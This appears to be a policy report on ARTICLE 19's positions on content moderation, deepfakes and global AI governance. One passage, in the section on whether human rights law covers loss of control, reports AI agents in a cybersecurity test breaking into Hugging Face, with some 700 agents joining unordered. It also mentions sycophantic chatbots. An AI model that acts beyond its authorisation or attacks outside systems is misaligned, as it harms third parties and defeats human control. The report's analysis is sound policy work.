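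By the end of 2025, neither the UK nor the EU had required services to scan encrypted messages. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use accredited technology to find child abuse material, including in private messages. Ofcom cannot do this until ministers approve minimum standards of accuracy, and the government told Parliament in 2023 that Ofcom would issue such orders only where technically feasible. The European Commission proposed compulsory detection orders in May 2022. The European Parliament voted to exclude end-to-end encrypted services, and in November 2025 EU governments agreed on a version that would leave scanning voluntary. The EU has so far moved much closer to ARTICLE 19's position than the UK, which has kept the power to order scanning in its law.

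### Notice, reasons and appeal

ARTICLE 19 has also proposed three remedies for users of public platforms. The most modest came from its Missing Voices campaign, a call for better accountability and transparency (ARTICLE 19, 2020). The campaign asked platforms to notify users whose posts they remove, explain why, and offer an appeal. The Kenyan commenter would receive a message identifying the word and the rule, and a chance to explain what the word meant in that debate.

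The main weakness of appeals is timing. An appeal that succeeds after two weeks does not help someone who was announcing a protest for Saturday. In the Kenyan case, the Oversight Board ruled about ten months after the African Union election that had prompted the discussion. Appeals also work only if users have the time and confidence to make them and someone competent reads them.

The EU has since made most of these demands law. The Digital Services Act, which began to apply in full in February 2024, requires platforms to give reasons when they remove or demote a post and to run a free internal complaints system. Users can then take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, though its decisions do not bind the platform. ARTICLE 19 welcomed these rules and suggested that other countries could copy parts of the Act.

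Early results suggest that independent review finds many mistakes. CMPF's *Ireland 2026* (2026), a study of media pluralism, cites a report in which reviewers overturned more than 75% of the platform decisions they examined. That figure is not an error rate for all removals, because users generally bring a dispute only when they feel wronged, platforms lost some cases by default for failing to respond, and some disputes were complaints that platforms had left harmful material up.

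The same Act may also cause some of the errors that are corrected on appeal. Allen argues in *The Digital Services Act* that the law encourages platforms to remove truthful and legal content. One reason is that a platform can become liable if it ignores a well-founded notice that a post is illegal. ARTICLE 19 worries about "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports platforms must prioritise, because police and other government agencies can qualify.

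### Social media councils

In 2018 ARTICLE 19 proposed the social media council, an independent body that would review platforms' moderation decisions against human rights standards. It took the idea from press councils, through which newspapers accept outside judgement without a state regulator. ARTICLE 19's *Social Media Councils* (2021) describes a plan for a pilot in Ireland, where the main platforms have their European headquarters.

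The Irish council would have a board of 13. Social media companies would nominate two members, civil society groups two, and journalists, academics and the media and advertising industries one each. These seven would then appoint six independent members through an open call. Regulators could attend as observers but not vote.

A user who had exhausted the platform's own appeals could complain to the council. It would ask whether the removal met international standards on free expression, in effect applying the three-part test to a company. It could tell the platform to restore or remove the post, apologise, grant a right of reply or publish the ruling, but it could not impose a fine. Posts would normally stay up while the council considered them. The council would choose cases that raised hard questions and also write general guidance. Platforms would join voluntarily and promise to follow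 its decisions.

The pilot got no further than talks in the period the 2021 report covers. ARTICLE 19 held meetings in Ireland from March 2020 to July 2021, found interest, and recommended a working group, but had not asked anyone for a commitment. *Platform://Democracy* (2023), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, found that most platforms had avoided setting up any such council. The nearest working model is Meta's Oversight Board, which had decided only 15 cases by October 2021. Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts but can reject its general recommendations. In Kenya, UNESCO and ARTICLE 19 launched a coalition on content moderation, according to KICTANet's *National Coalition on Freedom of Expression and Content Moderation Launched in Kenya*. The coalition does part of a council's work by bringing local knowledge to platforms. It submitted comments in the "tugeges" case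 but has no power to decide cases.

The American digital-rights group EFF likes the idea of more due process but fears that councils would either legitimise a broken system or become a "global speech police". It doesn't want platforms to choose council members or pay councils directly, and ARTICLE 19's plan does not fully meet either condition. Companies would nominate two of the 13 members, too few to control the votes. Funding is a greater risk because ARTICLE 19 expects platforms to provide at least part of the budget. Multi-year commitments would reduce that risk, but a company could still decline to renew.

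Enforcement is the harder problem. HIIG asks why a company with mainly economic interests would feel bound by a council. Press councils rely on publishers' concern for their reputation and their wish to avoid regulation, and both motives are weaker for a platform that already answers to regulators under the DSA. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Social Media Councils* (2021) also concludes that councils cannot correct moderation decisions in bulk and are more useful for improving companies' systems. The DSA's dispute bodies now offer European users much of the individual review that ARTICLE 19 wanted, so a council in Europe would now be useful mainly for developing shared standards.

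### Unbundling the feed

Appeals and councils leave the platform's power intact. ARTICLE 19's *Taming Big Tech* (2021) proposes to address that power through unbundling, under which a large platform would have to let other firms select and rank what its users see. The organisation argues that platforms choose posts that hold attention because advertisers pay for it, and that users put up with this because leaving would mean losing their contacts.

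Under ARTICLE 19's proposal, people opening a Facebook account would choose who arranges their feed, and existing users would get the same choice. They could pick Facebook or an outside provider, which might favour local news, show posts in order of time, or screen out abuse. Their profile, friends and photographs would remain on Facebook, and they could change provider at any time. Facebook could arrange the feed only if the user actively chose it, because ARTICLE 19 expects most people to stay with any default.

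Facebook would have to give these providers a technical connection to its service, such as an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software exchange data with another's. Access would have to be on fair and non-discriminatory terms that Facebook could not change at will. The duty would apply only to platforms with significant market power, and an independent regulator would oversee it. Facebook would not have to sell any part of its business. Regulators have long imposed a similar duty on telephone companies, requiring them to let competitors use their networks.

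Privacy is a serious problem because a provider needs your friends' posts to rank your feed, and your friends have not chosen that provider. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a quiz app collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never installed it. ARTICLE 19 would allow providers to process only the data they need to connect with the platform, and would have the law define each company's responsibilities. A regulator would then have to check that many small firms were following these rules, which is harder than supervising one large company.

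It is also unclear who would pay. A provider without targeted advertising needs subscriptions or donations, and ARTICLE 19 admits that such businesses may be less competitive at first. It suggests temporary public funding, an uncomfortable idea for a free-expression organisation because governments would be subsidising the firms that decide which news people see.

Users may not want to choose who builds their feed. The social network Bluesky already lets outsiders build feeds for its users, so the technology works, but people who join Bluesky are not typical of Facebook's billions of users. Many people would probably pick the provider they already know. ARTICLE 19 could reply that even if only a minority switched, that would put pressure on the platform to improve its own feed.

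Unbundling would not have helped the Kenyan commenter. It covers how a platform ranks posts and does not change the rules on illegal content, so an outside provider could not show a comment that Facebook had deleted. It would be more useful to people whose posts stay up but reach almost nobody.

The EU has adopted only a small part of the idea. The DSA requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that does not depend on profiling the user, but the platform still designs it. ARTICLE 19 has continued to campaign for more. In *Algorithmic plurality*, it and People vs Big Tech argue for opening up feeds on Meta's platforms, X and TikTok.

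### Generative AI, deepfakes and elections

ARTICLE 19 applies the same standard to false content however it was made. It applies the three-part test to limits on "disinformation", so falsehood alone does not justify a limit. It prefers that governments support varied media, teach people to judge what they see, and make platforms more open about how they recommend posts. In her 2026 interview, as Kenya approached an election campaign, Minayo also warned against platforms becoming almost an arm of government when officials want a post taken down.

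By this standard, a law could forbid a cloned voice that tells voters the wrong polling day, because the recording interferes with their right to vote. A ban on all synthetic images of candidates would fail because it would also cover obvious jokes. Satire makes enforcement difficult. *Disinformation dilemma*, a legal study, warns that both people and software can easily misclassify it, and that some people may pass off malicious falsehoods as satire. The EU's AI Act is milder. It requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, with a lighter duty for evident satire.

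Chatbots can restrict speech even earlier than upload filters do, by refusing to write something. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026) warns that badly designed filters in these tools can become censorship, although too little moderation can help discrimination and hate speech spread. It identifies a gap in monitoring undue restrictions on expression and calls for more oversight and disclosure. It also warns that chatbots that flatter users and mirror their political views may leave each person in an "audience of one", a problem that removing posts cannot solve. The note was due before the Council's ministers' deputies in April 2026 and is non-binding guidance for governments.

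Evidence from recent elections gives little support for sweeping bans on deepfakes. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections in 2024 and found that half were not deceptive. They judged that people could have made the rest cheaply without AI. In January 2024, automated calls in a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary, which he won anyway. In Slovakia, a fake recording of the liberal leader Michal Šimečka discussing how to rig the vote spread two days before the 2023 election. His party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording was the cause. Such effects are hard to measure, so this evidence does not rule out that a fake could swing a close race.

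A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote. Platforms did not perform well during the campaign. FuJo's *EDMO Ireland report examines if tech companies acted* describes company representatives who seemed unfamiliar with the election and repeatedly could not explain inconsistencies in how they applied their own rules. Platforms can remove fakes like the Connolly video quickly without endangering free expression, because a phone call to the campaign could settle whether it was true. Most political falsehoods are harder to check, and the human review that ARTICLE 19 prefers before removal can leave them online in the last days before a vote.

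## Where does ARTICLE 19 stand on AI safety and on global rules for AI?

ARTICLE 19 supports AI safety, but it uses the term mainly for harms that governments and companies already cause with AI, such as unlawful surveillance and discrimination. In 2018 it doubted that artificial general intelligence was plausible. In its statements on the 2023 and 2025 AI summits, it neither repeated nor withdrew that doubt, and it proposed nothing specific to address the risk that people could lose control of a very capable system.

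### From Bletchley to Paris

The UK government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss frontier AI, the most capable general models of the time. Governments there signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". As the summit opened, ARTICLE 19 told the UK to "halt and roll back" its mass surveillance systems. At the time, the policing minister was pressing police forces in England and Wales to double their face-recognition searches of recorded images and use live face-recognition cameras more widely. ARTICLE 19 also complained that the organisers had invited very few civil society groups and left little room for the workers and communities most affected by AI.

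ARTICLE 19 accused the government of inconsistency, arguing that a country that wants to lead on AI safety should not be violating people's rights with AI at home. It did not deny that extreme risks were real. The accusation was fair, but it has no bearing on whether the summit's subject deserved attention, because a government can restrict police cameras and test dangerous models at the same time.

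Fifteen months later, ARTICLE 19 had the opposite complaint about a summit in Paris, that discussion of risk was "largely absent". President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI, and the European Commission launched a scheme to raise €200 billion. ARTICLE 19's *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights* (2025) disputes two assumptions behind the event, that AI is inherently a force for good and that regulation holds back innovation. It compares Paris unfavourably with Bletchley, whose declaration had at least called the risks urgent. It does not discuss the Seoul summit of May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. ARTICLE 19 has long distrusted such voluntary promises.

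The Paris statement calls for AI safety "grounded in human rights". It lists misuse, discrimination, exploitative supply chains and environmental damage as dangers, but not loss of control over AI. "Misuse" could include a terrorist using a chatbot to design a pathogen, though ARTICLE 19 gives no such example. ARTICLE 19 was more concerned that the summit had concentrated on private companies and neglected police, migration and welfare agencies.

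Other digital rights groups have been more explicit, though they disagree. Access Now, which worked with ARTICLE 19 on emotion recognition, complains in its *UN Global Digital Compact* of fear-mongering over "science fiction risks that will never materialize". Fight for the Future, an American group, took nearly the opposite view in September 2026 in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously*. ARTICLE 19 adopted neither position at Bletchley or Paris.

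### The calls for a moratorium and for rights-based rules

By September 2026, the heads of major AI companies were themselves calling for a pause in development. On 29 September, a coalition of more than 60 civil society organisations and experts went further and demanded an immediate global moratorium on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) includes the text.

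The coalition would lift the moratorium only when five conditions are met. Independent assessors must certify models before release and confirm that the developer can contain them and shut them down. Companies must disclose serious incidents, failed tests and their safety spending. They must also carry out human rights due diligence, with civil and criminal liability for the company and its executives. Governments must ban capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including AI that improves itself faster than people can contain it. They must also strictly control the use of AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

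ARTICLE 19 did not call for a moratorium at Bletchley or Paris, or in a statement to the UN in March 2026. In Paris it described taking risks seriously as "a prerequisite for acceleration", which implies that development will continue. The moratorium is a coalition's position, so it can't be treated as ARTICLE 19's own policy.

On 2 October, a second coalition published a milder text, MAP-AI's *Centering human rights in AI governance* (2026). MAP-AI is a project on participation in AI governance, run by a research centre at National Law University Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, which promotes free expression and privacy in the technology industry. The signatories ask governments to base AI rules on international human rights law. They want new worries about advanced AI to strengthen attention to documented harms, not displace it. They also prefer several overlapping initiatives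 to a comprehensive treaty with a single global regulator.

That preference differs somewhat from the position of the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission, who had just called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Free-expression groups have good reason to be wary of a world regulator, since governments that censor their own citizens would help run it. But with many overlapping bodies, a company can build its models wherever the rules are weakest. This is a bigger problem for a system that could spread across the internet from one country with lax rules than for biased hiring software, which mostly harms people where it is used.

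MAP-AI's approach is close to ARTICLE 19's work at the UN, although ARTICLE 19's March 2026 statement takes no position on whether there should be a single regulator. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares the MAP-AI letter, which had 84 signatories by then, with three others from the same months, including one signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. All four letters recognise the need for independent oversight, but few people signed more than one. People concerned about human rights and people concerned about frontier AI still mostly organise separately.

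### Does human rights law cover loss of control?

The three-part test assumes that somebody has decided to restrict a right, as when police scan a crowd or a regulator orders a post removed. Loss of control means an AI system does something nobody decided on. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. No official had ordered it, so there was no decision to assess for proportionality or a basis in law. Human rights law also gives engineers no guidance on how to contain such agents. It usually provides a remedy after a violation, which would be of little use after a catastrophe.

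The best reply is that governments also have a duty to protect life, which applies before anyone is hurt. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people in the slum beside it. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life. It said that states must regulate dangerous activities, including their licensing and supervision. The UN committee that interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights likewise holds that states must act against reasonably foreseeable threats to life from private companies.

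On this reading, a government that hears warnings from the heads and staff of AI companies must act on them. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has started to speak in these terms. la diaria's *ONU alerta que la carrera por la IA pone en riesgo* (2026) reports his view that the risks of AI "are not hypothetical" and that they endanger the right to life, among other rights. OpenAI also has responsibilities under the UN Guiding Principles. It should have considered before the test what its agents might do to outsiders, and it should help repair the damage.

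This reply identifies who must act, but it leaves hard questions open. Istanbul had a report about one particular rubbish tip, but experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophic loss of control is, so a court might not consider it foreseeable. A state also owes these duties mainly to people within its jurisdiction, so a Kenyan harmed by a Californian company's model might have no claim against the United States. Engineers and regulators would still have to decide which tests a model must pass, as they do for aircraft. The moratorium coalition's conditions include due diligence as well as containment and shutdown, which suggests that the two kinds of rule can be combined. ARTICLE 19 could make the same argument without changing its principles, but it does not do so in its summit statements.

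### ARTICLE 19 at the United Nations

ARTICLE 19 has put more effort into the UN's slow work on AI. It has followed the Global Digital Compact since 2023, according to its *Global Digital Compact Townhall meeting* (2025). States adopted the Compact, a set of non-binding commitments, in September 2024. In it, they agreed to set up two bodies on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Scientific Panel has 40 experts who summarise research without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups. Neither body can make binding rules or inspect companies.

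While states were still negotiating the details, ARTICLE 19 proposed four principles for both bodies. The first, in its *Informal consultations with stakeholders* (2025), was a "multistakeholder model", in which civil society, companies and technical experts take part alongside governments. At the October 2025 meeting on the Compact, ARTICLE 19 asked UN officials to let these groups suggest topics for future meetings. If only governments attend, those that jail journalists can shape the discussion with no journalist there to object.

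ARTICLE 19 made more detailed demands in its *Informal Stakeholder Consultation On the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), delivered on 18 March. It wanted human rights and gender equality to be a standing item on the Dialogue's agenda. It asked the UN to broadcast the states' own consultations, accept written submissions on any outcome and let people take part online. It also proposed a permanent advisory group, modelled on the one that helps plan the UN's annual Internet Governance Forum. It wanted the Dialogue to draw on the UN's human rights office and to push companies to clarify their responsibilities under the Guiding Principles. Most of these demands concern who gets to speak rather than what the eventual rules should say.

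The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with human rights as one of its four main themes. That came close to what ARTICLE 19 had asked for, though human rights is not guaranteed to be a theme at the next meeting. A post summarised in Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI governance (MAP-AI)* concluded that the meeting had made room for civil society and the Global South but had not confronted "power structures". The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments, also wants the process to be open and based on human rights law, according to CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue*. António Guterres, who has repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control, is stepping down as Secretary-General, and much may now depend on who succeeds him. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) call the choice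 of successor critical in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*.

ARTICLE 19's regional offices sometimes support demands that go well beyond free expression. Its Mexico and Central America office signed a submission by the Global Digital Justice Forum to the UN human rights office. In it, the coalition suggested public registers of algorithms and asked governments to invest in open computing and address AI's ecological impact.

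### What did 193 states agree to?

ARTICLE 19 counts it among its 2024 achievements that the UN's entire membership of 193 states "adopted our position" that human rights should guide how AI is governed. This most likely refers to General Assembly resolution 78/265 of 21 March 2024. The United States proposed the resolution, more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote.

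In the passage closest to ARTICLE 19's position, states call on one another to stop using AI systems if it is "impossible" to run them without breaking international human rights law, or if they create "undue risks" for people's rights. In March 2026, ARTICLE 19 repeated the call to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law, describing it as the "flip side" of protecting rights at every stage of a technology's life.

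To apply the principle, a government has to ask whether any safeguards would make a system lawful. Police who get a court's permission to identify one murder suspect from recorded footage can probably meet the three-part test, so the law should regulate that use. ARTICLE 19 believes that no safeguard can justify scanning everybody who walks through a square, so that use should stop. But "impossible" is hard to prove, because police can nearly always offer another safeguard and the UN has no court that could rule it insufficient.

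The other half of the passage, on undue risk, would be more useful against loss of control. Most uses of a frontier model harm nobody, so operating one lawfully is hardly impossible, but even a small chance of catastrophe might be an undue risk. ARTICLE 19 left that half out of its March 2026 statement.

ARTICLE 19's claim is accurate about one passage, but it overstates the agreement. Much of the resolution is about using AI for economic development and sharing its benefits with poorer countries. It does not cover military AI, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations that no court can enforce. The UN human rights office had urged states in 2021 to ban AI that cannot comply with human rights law, so the idea was not ARTICLE 19's alone. ARTICLE 19 may well have helped get the language accepted. But China's support, given its use of mass surveillance, suggests that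 governments did not expect the resolution to restrict them much.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

States that want binding rules can join the Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened for signature in September 2024. The convention requires them to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, assess its risks and provide remedies. It takes effect after five states ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe.

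The convention has two large gaps. It exempts activities that protect national security, and it lets each state choose whether to apply the convention's obligations to private companies or deal with those companies through "other appropriate measures". For companies, the convention would improve on the Guiding Principles only in countries that choose to bind businesses. The UK has signed the convention but not ratified it. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December, asked the prime minister to ratify it and to introduce an AI bill that bans technologies incompatible with human rights. The letter had ten signatories, including Privacy International but not ARTICLE 19.

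### Technical standards

A law often leaves the details to technical standards, which are agreed specifications for building or testing products. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements if it follows the official European standards that cover them. Suppose such a standard accepted face-matching software that wrongly matches one person in 1,000. Police who scanned 100,000 people at a festival would flag about 100 innocent people, and the manufacturer could say that its product met the standard. The committee that chose the error rate would have largely decided whether the scanning was proportionate. Industry engineers dominate many such committees, and few charities can afford to send someone to meetings for years.

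ARTICLE 19's clearest result in this field concerns internet protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, rather than AI. In 2017 Niels ten Oever of ARTICLE 19 and Corinne Cath of the Oxford Internet Institute published *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations* through the Internet Research Task Force, which works alongside the main internet standards body. It lists questions for engineers to ask about a draft, such as whether the design would let someone in the middle of a connection read messages or block particular users. Ten Oever and another researcher published revised guidelines in 2024. The guidelines are voluntary, but engineers can use them to check a design before millions of devices depend on it.

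### Brazil

ARTICLE 19's Brazilian office works on legislation partly through Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a network of digital rights groups. The network supported a general AI bill that would set stricter duties for riskier systems and let people contest automated decisions. Before the Senate passed the bill in December 2024, senators removed social media recommendation systems from the high-risk list and kept broad exceptions for police face recognition. The network criticised both decisions. At the end of 2025, the lower house had still not voted on the bill.

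A separate bill on platforms stalled in Congress. In June 2025, the Supreme Court partly struck down Article 19 of Brazil's internet law, which shares the organisation's name by coincidence. It ruled that platforms can be liable for many kinds of illegal content if they ignore a complaint, even without a court order, though defamation still generally requires one. The ruling mostly goes against ARTICLE 19's view that courts should decide what is illegal.
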